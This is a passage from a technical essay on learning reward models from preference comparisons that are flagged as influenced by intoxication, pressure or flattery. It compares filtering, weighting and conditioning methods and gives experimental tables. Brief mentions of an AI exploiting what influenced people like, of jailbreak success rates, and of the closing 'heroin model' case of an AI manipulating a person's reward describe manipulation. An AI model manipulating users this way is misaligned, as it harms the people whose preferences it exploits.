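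The next table compares the two kinds of weight when the responses have equal scores. The "push" is the rate at which a comparison's contribution to the loss falls as the chosen response's lead grows. A negative push favours the rejected response.

| Weight | Push with a loss weight | Push with a reliability weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
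| 0 | 0 | −0.50 |

A developer who reads that flagged comparisons should have "a weight of one half" needs to know which kind of weight the writer means.

Loss weights and reliability weights also differ when the model strongly disagrees with a record. If the chosen response scores 4 points below the rejected one, ordinary training pushes the scores toward the recorded preference with a strength of 0.98. A loss weight of 0.9 reduces this to 0.88, while a reliability weight of 0.9 reduces it to 0.12 because it treats the record as probably wrong. This helps when the model is right, but it slows correction when the model is wrong.

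### One flip rate for the whole dataset

The simplest way to set reliability weights is to assume that every choice has the same chance ε of being recorded backwards, so that w = 1 − ε for every comparison. Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in a 2023 technical note, approximates the exact loss under this assumption. It weights the loss for the recorded choice by 1 − ε and the loss for the opposite choice by ε. *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) derives this approximation as an upper bound on the exact loss and points out that it is biased. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) proposes robust DPO, a different loss that removes the effect of random flips on average.

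If a quarter of all choices were recorded backwards, a true preference of 80% would appear as 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20% = 65%, as in the worked example. With ε = 0.25, robust DPO's loss recovers (0.65 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.50) = 80%. Conservative DPO's loss gives 0.75 × 65% + 0.25 × 35% = 57.5%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 65%, because it flips a quarter of the labels again. The extra flipping makes the model less confident, which can prevent overfitting but does not remove the bias.

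Experiments have given conflicting results on whether conservative or robust DPO works better. In the tests of meta-learned weights, GPT-5.1 compared each method's responses with those of ordinary DPO in six settings, all with random flips. Conservative DPO lost more often than it won in all six, and robust DPO won more often than it lost. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite for one set of tests, in which the chance of a flip depended on the content of the comparison. On a small language model trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-rated responses, conservative DPO had a higher win rate than ordinary DPO at every flip rate from 10% to 40%, and robust DPO had a lower one.

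Neither method uses flags or distinguishes suspect comparisons from sound ones. Correcting each comparison by a different amount seems to help. For each comparison, Wang, Zheng and colleagues averaged the score gap across their ten reward models and converted it into a target probability. They trained a new reward model on these targets, then trained a chatbot on that model's scores. GPT-4 judged this chatbot better than one trained with ordinary RLHF on 69 of 100 harmlessness prompts and worse on 7. On helpfulness prompts, GPT-4 preferred it on 24 and the ordinary chatbot on 16.

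### Predicting the flip rate from features

Xu and colleagues let the flip rate depend on the comparison. Their method, flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), estimates it by logistic regression:

ε = σ(ω₀ + ω₁h₁ + ω₂h₂ + …),

where the h's are features of the comparison and training learns the ω's. The features describe the lengths of the two responses, how predictable the language model finds their text, and their scores. None depends on which response the person chose. Training first fits the flip model for a while, then alternates between it and the language model.

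An influence flag would fit easily into this formula as one more feature, equal to 1 for flagged comparisons and 0 for the rest. Training could then set how much a flag reduces trust, so the developer would not have to. Separate flags for intoxication, pressure and flattery could each have their own coefficient. Xu and colleagues did not try this, but they derived their loss for reward models before adapting it to DPO, so the loss would work with either.

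FA-DPO was tested on a version of UltraFeedback with the most closely matched pairs removed. Comparisons that a randomly initialised logistic model marked as likely flips were reversed, and accuracy was then measured on unreversed comparisons.

| Choices reversed | Ordinary DPO | Robust DPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 10% | 61.8% | 65.9% | 67.2% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
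| 30% | 55.4% | 56.9% | 71.0% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

Two larger language models showed the same pattern. With 40% of comparisons reversed, the method reached accuracies of about 78% to 79%, against 62% to 65% for ordinary DPO. These gains are large, but the test suited the method because it used a logistic model both to reverse comparisons and to detect the reversals. Xu and colleagues made detection harder by giving the detecting model only the length features. Even so, features of the text determined exactly which comparisons were reversed, whereas an influence flag with 60% recall gives only a rough indication of which ones are.

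Xu and colleagues prove that FA-DPO training finds the true preferences if the flip rates are right, and that it finds the right flip rates if the model already predicts the true preferences. Neither proof covers a developer who starts with both unknown, and that gap matters for flags. The order of training also matters in practice. On a second dataset with 20% of choices reversed, accuracy was 97% to 99% when the flip model started training first and 77% to 85% when it did not.

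### A weight for every comparison

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* goes further and estimates a separate reliability weight for each comparison from the scores alone. The method, RW-DPO, works as follows:

1. Train with ordinary DPO, giving every comparison a weight of 1.
2. For each comparison, compute the score gap s between the chosen and rejected responses. Divide it by a measure of how widely the gaps spread across the dataset, and convert the result into the agreement m.
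3. Keep the weight at 1 if the model agrees with the record or contradicts it only mildly. Otherwise lower the weight, and lower it more for a stronger contradiction.
4. Train the model further with the new weights.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

Step 3 balances fit against a penalty on −log w. Without the penalty, the best weight for any comparison the model contradicts would be 0, and the model would reverse every such comparison. The penalty levels off at low weights, so a comparison that has already lost most of its weight can fall to 0 without increasing the penalty. Two settings determine when a comparison starts to lose weight and whether it can be fully reversed. The language-model experiments used settings that ruled out reversal, and the most strongly contradicted comparisons stopped at a weight of about 0.54, which makes them nearly uninformative.

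The experiments trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons, with 0% to 30% of the labels reversed at random. The main competing method was *PLC-DPO* (2026), which estimates how likely each record is to be correct, reversed or a tie, and mixes the corresponding losses. A separate reward model compared the responses with those from ordinary DPO trained on unreversed labels, so a 50% win rate means the two were rated equally good.

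| Choices reversed | Ordinary DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | PLC-DPO | RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | – | – | 53.8% | 52.8% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 43.9% | 49.4% | 53.7% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 36.6% | 46.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 29.9% | 40.0% | 54.0% | 55.1% |

RW-DPO kept its quality as labeling errors increased, but probably not by finding the errors. It lowered the weights of about 30% of the reversed comparisons and 11% to 13% of the correct ones. PLC-DPO did equally well, although it applied its corrections to reversed and correct comparisons alike. Both also beat ordinary DPO when no labels were reversed. Much of the benefit may therefore come from softer training in general.

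With 30% of training labels reversed, RW-DPO ranked 61.2% of unreversed test comparisons correctly, compared with 65.3% for ordinary DPO and 66.9% for conservative DPO. This is almost the opposite of their order for response quality. Ranking responses correctly is a reward model's main job, so the win rates are weak evidence that RW-DPO would improve one.

Influence is also unlikely to affect comparisons at random. In simulations, the researchers concentrated the reversed labels on comparisons with a high value of some feature unrelated to the true preference. They measured the angle between the learned and true preference directions, where 0° means the model ranks every pair correctly. With 20% of labels reversed and skewed features, the error was 22° for RW-DPO and 24° for ordinary DPO. With 40% reversed, both were off by about 58°, compared with 9° for a model trained on correct labels.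 None of the other methods recovered the true direction either.

The cause is in step 1. If the errors push the first model in the wrong direction, its predictions will match the wrong records and contradict the right ones, and the later steps will preserve the mistake. Flags could help, because a developer could train the first model only on unflagged comparisons and add the rest at step 2. Nobody appears to have tested this.

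There is also a limit that no algorithm can overcome. Suppose someone knows the true score gap d between two responses and sees one recorded choice, which is equally likely to be faithful or reversed. The researchers prove that even the best possible guess about which it is will be wrong with probability

1 / (1 + e^|d|).

For candour and flattery in the worked example, the gap d is 1.39 and the error rate is 20%. A fifth of sober people prefer flattery, so a choice of flattery may be a sincere minority view. At a gap of 3, the error rate falls to about 5%. Identifying every reversal in a dataset requires gaps of around the natural logarithm of its size. For 10,000 comparisons, that is a gap of 9.2, at which people would choose the better response 99.99% of the time. To identify reversals more reliably, a developer needs a second judgment of the same pair or information about the circumstances,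 such as a flag.

### Reliability weights in the worked example

Influenced people chose A 30% of the time. Treating this as a partial reversal of the sober 80% means solving w × 0.80 + (1 − w) × 0.20 = 0.30, which gives w = 1/6. Sober comparisons have w = 1. Averaging over the people in each group gives the reliability weights:

- unflagged: 0.84 × 1 + 0.16 × 1/6 = 0.87
- flagged: 0.28 × 1 + 0.72 × 1/6 = 0.40

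With these weights, a true preference of 80% for A predicts that A will be chosen in 72% of unflagged comparisons and 44% of flagged ones. These match the recorded shares, so training arrives at 80% and the correct score gap of 1.39, whereas filtering reached only 72%. A flagged choice for one response now counts as weak evidence for the other, and the weight of 0.87 on unflagged comparisons corrects for the influenced ones that the flag missed.

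The flag and the choice together predict reversals better than either does alone. Under these weights, 86% of flagged choices of B are reversals, compared with 38% of unflagged choices of B and 27% of flagged choices of A.

But the calculation started from the sober preference, which is what the reward model is supposed to find. The recorded choices on this pair fit other answers equally well. For example, a true preference of 72%, with weights of 1 and 0.36, also predicts 72% and 44%. A developer could find out which answer is right by asking sober people to judge the pair, or by taking the weights from other pairs where the true preference is known.

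Borrowing works only if influence reverses every preference to the same degree, and it probably does not. Suppose response A adds up a bill correctly, response B makes a mistake, and 95% of sober people choose A. Flattery lowers this share only to 90%. If the flag works as before, 94.2% of the unflagged choices are for A, so filtering would be nearly right. But with reliability weights of 0.87 and 0.40, the model's predicted share of unflagged choices for A cannot exceed 87%, even if everyone truly prefers A. Training therefore raises A's lead over B without limit, when the correct lead is 2.94.

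The right weights for this pair would be 0.99 and 0.96. FA-DPO could learn separate weights for arithmetic and flattery only if its features distinguished the two, and response length does not distinguish them.

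## The case for giving the reward model the flag as an input

Conditioning gives the flag to the reward model during training, so the model can learn from the data how influence changes people's choices. The developer doesn't have to decide how much a flagged comparison should count, or assume that influence reverses every preference to the same degree. That assumption made the reliability weights fail on the arithmetic pair, where flattery barely changed people's choices.

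The next table shows the recorded choices for both pairs, with the worked example's imperfect flag.

| Pair | A's share, unflagged | A's share, flagged | Score gap, unflagged | Score gap, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid A, flattering B | 72% | 44% | 0.94 | −0.24 |
| Correct bill A, wrong bill B | 94.2% | 91.4% | 2.79 | 2.36 |

A reward model that receives the flag can fit all four shares. It can learn that people in flagged comparisons lean slightly towards flattery but judge arithmetic almost as well as everyone else. When the developer fixes the flag at "not influenced", the model uses only the reward gaps it learned for unflagged comparisons.

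Conditioning also keeps every comparison. A flattered person still prefers a correct bill to a wrong one, and a drunk person still prefers an answer in a language they can read. Filtering discards this evidence, and down-weighting reduces its effect along with that of the errors. A conditioned model can learn the preferences that influenced and uninfluenced people share from both groups' comparisons, and use the flag to account for where their preferences differ.

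A developer can also check what the model has learned about influence by scoring the same two responses with the flag on and off. If turning the flag on raises the scores of flattering responses and hardly affects arithmetic, the model has probably learned a real effect of influence. If it mainly raises the scores of long responses, the flag may be tracking something other than influence. This knowledge of what influenced people like could be misused once an AI system is trained on the scores.

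### Why the flag cannot simply add to the score

Let c be 1 for a flagged comparison and 0 for an unflagged one. The simplest way to use the flag would be to add a term for it to the score:

r(y, c) = r₀(y) + b × c,

where y is a response and b is a number that training sets. But the flag describes the person, so it has the same value for both responses in a comparison. The score gap is then

(r₀(A) + bc) − (r₀(B) + bc) = r₀(A) − r₀(B).

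The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so the flag cancels out. Changing b doesn't change the loss, and b therefore gets no gradient from it. In the worked example, the model learns 65%, as it would without the flag.

It is easy to add the flag in the wrong place. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the usual way to build a reward model. Developers take a pretrained language model and replace the layer that predicts words with a linear layer that turns the model's final internal state into a single score. If a developer attaches the flag to that final state, the linear layer multiplies it by a weight and adds the result to the score. The code will run and the loss will fall, but the flag will have no effect.

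Kobalczyk and van der Schaar make the same point about prompts. A reward model could ignore a prompt's topic if the topic only added to the score, but they argue that it usually changes which qualities matter. For example, people want a summary to be more concise than a piece of creative writing. To be useful as an input, an influence flag must likewise change how much some quality of a response is worth.

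Another option is to let the flag multiply the score gap. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) uses such a multiplier for annotators' commitment. When it is 1, the annotator follows the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, and when it is 0, they choose at random. A multiplier doesn't cancel, and it suits states such as exhaustion that make people's choices more random.

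However, multiplying the reward gap between two responses by a positive number never changes which one wins. Raj (2026) proves a similar result for ratings in *PEBS*. Correcting a reward model's predictions with a separate slope and offset for each of 1,394 raters in PRISM brought them closer to the raters' actual scores, but the share of pairs ranked correctly stayed at 68.3%. No single multiplier fits the worked example, where influence does change the winner on one pair. Turning a sober preference of 80% into 30% on that pair requires a multiplier of −0.61, while turning 95% into 90% on the arithmetic pair requires 0.75.

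The flag therefore has to interact with the content of the response:

r(y, c) = r₀(y) + c × h(y),

where h(y) is the amount that influence adds to the score of response y. The gap becomes

r₀(A) − r₀(B) + c × (h(A) − h(B)).

With a perfect flag, the candid response (A) scores 1.39 points above the flattering one (B) in the sober condition and 0.85 points below it in the influenced condition, so h(A) − h(B) is −2.23. Influence therefore shifts the gap by 2.23 points toward the flattering response, compared with only 0.75 points toward the wrong answer on the arithmetic pair. Setting c to 0 removes h from the scores and leaves r₀, the sober preference.

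### Three designs

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar built three reward models that let a context variable interact with the response. All three start from an embedding, a list of numbers that an existing language model uses to represent the prompt and response.

The simplest design puts a tag in the input. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar attached the context variable to the embedding and passed both through a three-layer neural network, which can combine the variable with features of the text. A developer who trains the whole language model can instead write the tag in words before the prompt, as Yan and colleagues did with their quality tags for robots. This requires almost no new code, and comparisons with a blank flag can get a third tag.

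In the next design, a shared network turns the embedding into a set of features, and two smaller networks, called heads, turn those features into scores. One head trains on flagged comparisons and the other on unflagged ones. The flag never enters the shared network, so a response has the same features whether or not the comparison is flagged, and only the way those features are scored differs. To score a response as "not influenced", the developer uses the head trained on unflagged comparisons.

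The third design adds an adversarial term. Another small network tries to guess the flag from the shared features, and the shared network trains to make this guess fail. It minimises

preference loss − λ × guessing loss,

where λ sets how much the guessing matters. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set it to 1. The aim is to remove features that show only what kind of prompt a person tends to write, and keep those that affect their choice.

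The adversarial term could make the reward model worse when the flag marks flattery. Flagged comparisons would nearly always contain a flattering response, so the guessing network could use flattery to predict the flag. Training would then push the shared network to stop representing flattery, which the reward model has to recognise to score it correctly. The term is safer for flags that mark intoxication or fatigue, which don't depend on what the responses say.

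### When conditioning beats filtering

On a single pair of responses, conditioning has no advantage over filtering. In the worked example, the model fits 540 choices of A in 750 unflagged comparisons and 110 in 250 flagged ones. Scoring both responses as "unflagged" therefore gives A a 72% chance of being chosen and a gap of 0.94, the same as filtering. The flagged comparisons don't affect this result, because h can take whatever value fits them. Conditioning also does no better than filtering with the 120 influenced comparisons that the flag missed.

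Any gain must come from patterns that different comparisons share. In the earlier example, a perfect flag marks 190 of the 200 comparisons about bereavement. Filtering leaves ten, and an estimate based on those has a typical error of about 13 percentage points. Now suppose that distress lowers the share choosing response A from 80% to 30%, and has the same effect on many other topics where both calm and distressed people made comparisons. A conditioned model can learn from those topics that distress lowers the gap by 2.23, then correct for this in the 190 flagged comparisons. If it learned the shift exactly, its typical error on bereavement would be about 2.5 points.

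The correction is accurate only if distress has the same effect on every topic. If distress moves the gap only half as far on bereavement, so that 57% of distressed people choose A, the model would still correct for the full shift and estimate the sober preference at about 92%, which is 12 points too high. That error is nearly as large as filtering's typical error, and collecting more flagged comparisons would not reduce it.

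The model should therefore rely on other topics only as much as their similarity justifies. Raj had a similar problem with raters, because some had given few ratings. His method estimates each rater's slope and offset separately, then pulls them towards the average for all raters. The weight on a rater's own estimate is

τ² / (τ² + V),

where τ² measures how much raters truly differ and V measures the random error in that rater's estimate. With one correction for everyone, the typical error was 25.5 points on a 100-point scale. Fully separate corrections reduced it to 23.7, and Raj's compromise reduced it to 23.3.

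The same formula could apply to a flag's effect on different topics, though nobody appears to have tried this. If the effect varies between topics with a standard deviation of 0.5, the bereavement estimate would get a weight of about 0.28 and the average over other topics would get the remaining 0.72, because ten calm comparisons estimate the shift only roughly. An ordinary neural network also shares information between topics, but the developer cannot see directly how much.

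### Overlap

To separate the effect of influence from the effect of the topic, a reward model needs overlap, meaning that similar prompts and responses occur both with and without the influence. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar state the condition as

0 < P(prompt, A, B | c) < 1

for every prompt, every pair of responses and every value of c. Exact texts rarely repeat, so they also give a weaker version in which only combinations of relevant features, such as topic and tone, must occur under every value of c.

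Overlap often fails when people write their own prompts. In one of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's examples, medical experts ask about niche topics and also prefer answers full of jargon. Grieving people likewise tend to ask about grief. If a developer assigns prompts to annotators at random, drunk and sober annotators will see the same kinds of prompts. Random assignment doesn't solve the problem for flattery, because the response causes the influence. The developer would need people who can read the flattering response without being flattered, such as annotators judging feedback on somebody else's essay.

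Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested what happens as overlap disappears, using the 2022 helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. In the helpfulness part, people asked for assistance and chose the more helpful response. In the harmlessness part, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour, and the labels favour the more harmless response. Other researchers had added synthetic labels for the response that would win under the other objective, which let Kobalczyk and van der Schaar pair either type of prompt with either objective.

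ρ is the share of comparisons in which the prompt type matches the person's objective. At ρ = 1, as in the original dataset, everyone with a harmlessness objective writes provocative prompts and everyone with a helpfulness objective asks for assistance. At ρ = 0.5, the objective is unrelated to the prompt type. The six training sets had values of ρ from 0.5 to 1, and each contained 30,000 comparisons, split equally between the two objectives. The reward models received the objective as an input but not the prompt type. The table shows accuracy on new comparisons for four values of ρ.

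| ρ | Mismatched: tag | Mismatched: heads | Mismatched: adversarial | Matched: tag | Matched: heads | Matched: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 60.9% | 66.0% | 66.3% |
| 0.8 | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 63.7% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| 0.9 | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 64.2% | 67.9% | 68.4% |
| 1.0 | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 64.1% | 67.9% | 68.4% |

With no overlap, all three designs scored just below 55% on mismatched comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Two explanations fit every training comparison equally well: people with a harmlessness objective prefer cautious responses, or provocative prompts call for cautious responses whoever is judging.

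The same ambiguity could make conditioning worse than filtering. If only grieving people ask about grief, the model may learn to score the responses they chose highly for any question about grief, putting the whole effect into r₀ instead of h. Setting the flag to "not influenced" would then leave the influenced preference in the scores. Filtering would remove those comparisons, and the resulting gap in the dataset would at least be visible.

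A developer who ran the usual accuracy check, on comparisons like the training data, would miss this and think the model had improved. As ρ rose from 0.5 to 1, the adversarial model's accuracy rose by about two points on matched comparisons but fell by ten on mismatched ones.

Even a little overlap helped, though how much depended on the model's design. Lowering ρ from 1 to 0.9 mismatched a tenth of the comparisons. This gave the adversarial model about half the improvement it got from full randomisation, but gave the model with a simple tag only a fifth of its improvement. For influence flags, this suggests getting sober judgments on a modest share of the topics where nearly everything is flagged, and using separate heads instead of a simple tag.

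Results for influence flags could be better or worse than these. Switching from helpfulness to harmlessness can reverse what counts as a good response, whereas many kinds of influence leave most judgments unchanged, so a reward model may generalise better across flags than it did across objectives. But the objective labels in the experiment were always correct, unlike influence flags. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also kept the language model fixed and trained only small networks on its embeddings. A fully trained reward model might use the overlap better, or overfit more.

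In a separate experiment on UltraFeedback, they trained ordinary reward models on data in which truthfulness and instruction-following were increasingly correlated, then tested them on comparisons where the two qualities favoured different responses. Accuracy fell from 64.5% with no correlation to 57.8% with a correlation of 0.9, although the two qualities still varied separately in some training comparisons. Even when the training data has some overlap, there may therefore be too little for a reward model to learn from.

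### Flags available only during training

Machine-learning researchers use the term "privileged information" for inputs that are available during training but not when the model is in use. An influence flag is an example, because there is no choice to flag yet when a reward model scores a new response. Much of the earlier research on privileged information concerns image classification with unreliable labels.

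*Transfer and Marginalize* (Collier, Jenatton and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method called TRAM. Suppose some annotators label images at random. A network that can see who provided each label can attribute the random labels to those annotators, and won't distort the features it learns from the images to fit them. TRAM trains a shared network with two heads, one of which sees privileged information such as the annotator's identity. Only that head can change the shared features, and the other head makes the predictions after training.

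In a small simulation, Collier and colleagues replaced 30% of labels with random ones, then trained one network with an indicator of which labels were random and another without it. They then fitted a simple classifier to each network's features. The classifier agreed with the best possible classifier on 96.7% of cases for the network trained with the indicator, compared with 91.0% for the other.

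In *When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Collier and colleagues (2023) tested which kinds of privileged information help. One dataset was a version of CIFAR-10N, a collection of small images labeled by people, in which about 40% of the labels were wrong. They tried TRAM and a slower method that averages the network's predictions over about 1,000 values of the privileged input. An ordinary network without privileged information classified 80.6% of test images correctly.

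| Privileged information | TRAM | Averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator details, averaged over batches of images | 80.5% | 82.0% |
| Whether each label is clean or noisy | 87.9% | 91.2% |
| The recorded label itself | 48.9% | 22.6% |

The clean-or-noisy indicator is a nearly perfect influence flag, and it recovered most of the accuracy lost to bad labels. Training on correct labels gave 93.5% accuracy. The batch averages helped little, but on a related dataset with details about each label, TRAM raised accuracy from 55.0% to 64.9%. Developers who build flags from session metadata should therefore record that metadata for each comparison where possible.

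An input that revealed the label did great harm, because the network could copy the label from it and learn little about the images. If people mostly regret choosing flattery, flags based on regret have a similar weakness and would make a conditioned model overvalue candour, as filtering does.

The way both methods make predictions is wrong for influence flags. They estimate an average over the privileged information, because nobody knows which annotator would label a new image. In the worked example, three quarters of comparisons are unflagged, so the average is

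0.75 × 72% + 0.25 × 44% = 65%,

which is what ordinary training gives. A perfect flag would not help either, since 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30% is also 65%. Fixing the flag at "not influenced" gives 72% with the imperfect flag and 80% with the perfect one.

Averaging did less damage in the image experiments because they measured only whether the top prediction was right. The correct label can remain the most likely one even when 40% of labels are wrong. A reward model also needs the right gap between scores, and if influence is common enough, averaging can change which response scores higher. A developer can still use TRAM's method of protecting the shared features, but should score responses with the head that takes the flag as input.

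### Evidence from language-model pretraining

Researchers have compared filtering, weighting and conditioning most directly in pretraining, where a language model learns to predict large amounts of text. There, the flags describe the text rather than a person judging it.

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* tested filtering, weighting and conditioning on small models with three goals: avoiding offensive language, avoiding personal details such as email addresses, and writing Python code that follows the official style guide. Automatic scorers rated every sentence or line of code. Filtering dropped the documents with low average scores and repeated the rest to fill the training budget. Conditioning put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line, then prompted the model with "good" when it wrote new text. Two weighting methods made high-scoring text count for more.

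Conditioning reduced the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. It was also the only method that was Pareto-optimal on all three tasks, meaning that no other method did better on both the target behaviour and similarity to a much more capable model. Filtering produced the fewest style errors in code and did better on a test of programming ability, but on two tasks it moved the model furthest from the more capable one. Both weighting methods improved behaviour only slightly and reduced ability.

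The test favoured conditioning in two ways. The markers applied to single sentences or lines, while the filter had to keep or drop whole documents. The researchers also judged the results with the same scorers that had set the markers, so by the test's own standard the markers had no errors except those caused by the choice of cutoff.

Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective X Training*, applied the idea to models with 7.5 to 12 billion parameters. A language model rated each document on a five-step scale from "low" to "high", and the rating became a tag at the start of the document. To compare tagging with filtering, they continued training on mathematical text using only the top tier, the top two tiers or the top three. Including lower tiers gave better results for the same computation. Training on the top tier alone eventually made the model worse, probably because the same documents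 were repeated too many times.

All three of these datasets had tags, so the experiment shows that tagged lower-quality text is worth keeping, but not how much the tags helped. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, 2026) found that, with enough computation, pretraining worked best without any filtering. Some of the benefit of keeping data may therefore come from having more of it. This is a weaker reason to keep influenced comparisons, because collecting more of them does not remove their bias.

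Removing bad examples can also leave a model unprepared for them. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, found that when a model was trained only on the safest web text, attempts to get harmful answers from it succeeded 43.8% of the time, up from 38.8%. They suggest that a model never trained on unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. Similarly, removing flagged comparisons may leave few flattering responses in a reward model's training data, giving it little basis for scoring them.

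Maini and colleagues also inserted a warning tag into unsafe text. When the model wrote an answer, a search procedure discarded the continuations most likely to lead to the tag. Attacks succeeded about 8% of the time when the tags were in the pretraining data, compared with about 30% when they appeared only in later fine-tuning. Other changes to the pretraining data, such as adding examples of refusals, had already lowered the rate to 20%, so the tags may not account for the whole difference. A follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), found that this search procedure gave the safest results when the interventions began at the start of pretraining. A developer should probably include influence flags from the start of reward-model training too, rather than add them to a finished model.

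Filtering works better than conditioning when the goal is to stop a model from learning something. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from pretraining data, down to individual words and word fragments. Their largest models then needed about 7,000 times as much computation to learn about medicine, and the effect grew with model size. A developer would therefore have reason to filter to keep a reward model from learning what influenced people like, but has more to gain from conditioning if the goal is accurate sober scores on topics where many comparisons are flagged.

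The obvious tag to set after training is not always the best one. Cui and colleagues found that a model trained on code solved 36.0% of problems on a standard programming test with the tag set to "high" and 44.8% with "medium-low". Only about 3.5% of the code had the "high" tag, and much of it followed similar templates, so setting the tag to "high" also made the model write in that narrow style. This problem is less likely with an influence flag, because "not influenced" will usually be the more common value. But if most unflagged comparisons come from paid annotators and most flagged ones from ordinary users, setting the flag to "not influenced" will also make the scores reflect the annotators' tastes.

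## Whether a flagged answer is noise, a reversal or a different preference

Filtering, down-weighting and conditioning each suit a different assumption about how influence affects people's choices. Someone too drunk to read the responses may pick at random, someone under pressure may give the opposite of their real answer, and a flattered person may sincerely prefer the response that praises them. These cases differ in how much a reward model can learn from the flagged comparison about what the person would prefer without the influence.

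### Three models of an influenced choice

As before, p and q are the shares of sober and influenced people who choose response A, and d is the sober score gap, so p = σ(d). The three accounts give different formulas for q:

- Coin toss: q = 1/2, whatever the two responses are.
- Reversal: q = wp + (1 − w)(1 − p), where w is the reliability weight.
- Different preference: q = σ(d + s), where s is the shift that the influence adds to the gap. It can differ from one pair of responses to the next.

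The next table shows the share choosing A that a reward model would learn under each of them for the two pairs from earlier sections, with 700 sober comparisons, 300 influenced ones and a perfect flag. The loss weight on flagged comparisons is 1/2, and the reliability weight is 1/6, the earlier value for the candour pair.

| What influenced people do | Sober share | Influenced share | Ordinary training | Loss weight | Reliability weight | Filtering or conditioning |
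|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin (candour pair) | 80% | 50% | 71% | 75% | 76% | 80% |
| Reverse their preference (candour pair) | 80% | 30% | 65% | 71% | 80% | 80% |
| Have a different preference (arithmetic pair) | 95% | 90% | 93.5% | 94% | 82% | 95% |

Filtering and conditioning give the correct answer in every row because both take it from the sober comparisons. A loss weight always leaves some bias. The reliability weight is correct for reversals, but on the arithmetic pair it gives a worse result than no correction.

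Filtering can still waste information. Statisticians use a quantity called Fisher information to measure how much one observation narrows down an unknown number. For the candour pair, one influenced choice provides the following amount of information about d, relative to one sober choice:

- coin toss: 0
- reversal: (2w − 1)² × p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q)) = 0.34
- different preference: q(1 − q) / (p(1 − p)) = 1.31

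The 300 influenced comparisons are therefore worth nothing, about 100 sober comparisons, or about 390, depending on which of the three cases holds. The last two figures assume that the developer already knows w or s from other pairs. The last figure is above 300 because choices are most informative when people split almost evenly, and influenced people are closer to an even split than sober ones.

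*Human irrationality* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion about people who are systematically irrational. Their mistakes can give extra information about what they want, provided the model of those mistakes is correct. Wrongly assuming that they are rational can be worse than learning nothing from them.

Filtering works best if flagged answers are coin tosses, reliability weights if they are reversals at a known rate, and conditioning if they reflect a different preference whose effect the reward model can learn from other comparisons. A developer who doesn't know which case applies loses least by filtering, as long as enough sober comparisons remain. Conditioning can go wrong on coin tosses if the reward model applies a shift learned from other topics. Coin tosses reduce the gap by 1.39 points on the candour pair and 2.94 on the arithmetic pair, so a shift learned from one would be wrong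 for the other.

### Why the choices alone cannot settle it

Several models can fit the same numbers on a single pair. For example, the reliability weight of 1/6 and the shift of −2.23 both turn 80% into 30%. Some models make identical predictions on every pair. If influenced people answer by coin toss a fifth of the time and otherwise answer as they would when sober, the totals are the same as if they had reversed a tenth of their answers.

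With sober and influenced choices on many pairs of answers, a developer could plot how often people choose an answer when influenced against how often they choose it when sober. Coin tosses would give a flat line at 50%, and a constant rate of reversal would give a sloping straight line. A different preference would usually give scattered points, with the two shares far apart on pairs involving flattery and close together on arithmetic. Even a perfect plot would only show how behaviour changes, not which behaviour reveals what the person really wants.

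Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, explain why. They divide an explanation of behaviour into a reward function, which describes what someone wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. An observer sees only the actions. Consider a person who always picks flattery. Three explanations fit perfectly:

- The person wants flattery and chooses rationally.
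- The person hates flattery and always chooses what they want least.
- The person has no preference and picks flattery regardless.

Any reward function can fit any behaviour if it is paired with the right planner. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't resolve this ambiguity. They define the simplest explanation as the one with the shortest computer program. All three explanations above are about as short as any explanation can be, because each needs only a few extra lines once the program contains the behaviour itself. Reversing both the reward function and the planner also adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity can't separate a sensible account of someone's preferences from its exact opposite.

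They also argue that a believable account is longer than these crude ones because it has to specify the size of every bias. For example, it has to explain why an irrelevant number seems to change what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They offer this claim as a conjecture, and the proofs assume a "reasonable" programming language, a term nobody has fully defined.

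Nobody believes an annotator always picks what they hate, but we reject that idea because of what we already assume about people. Reward models contain the same assumption, since the Bradley–Terry model is a planner in which people more often pick the response they prefer. Few would object to using it for sober comparisons. The disagreement is about whether it also holds for influenced ones.

### The person who asks for a drug while on it

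The LessWrong post *Heroin model: AI manipulates unmanipulatable reward* gives the example of a person who mildly avoids heroin if they have not taken any, but desperately seeks more once they have. An AI system must decide whether to force the drug on them.

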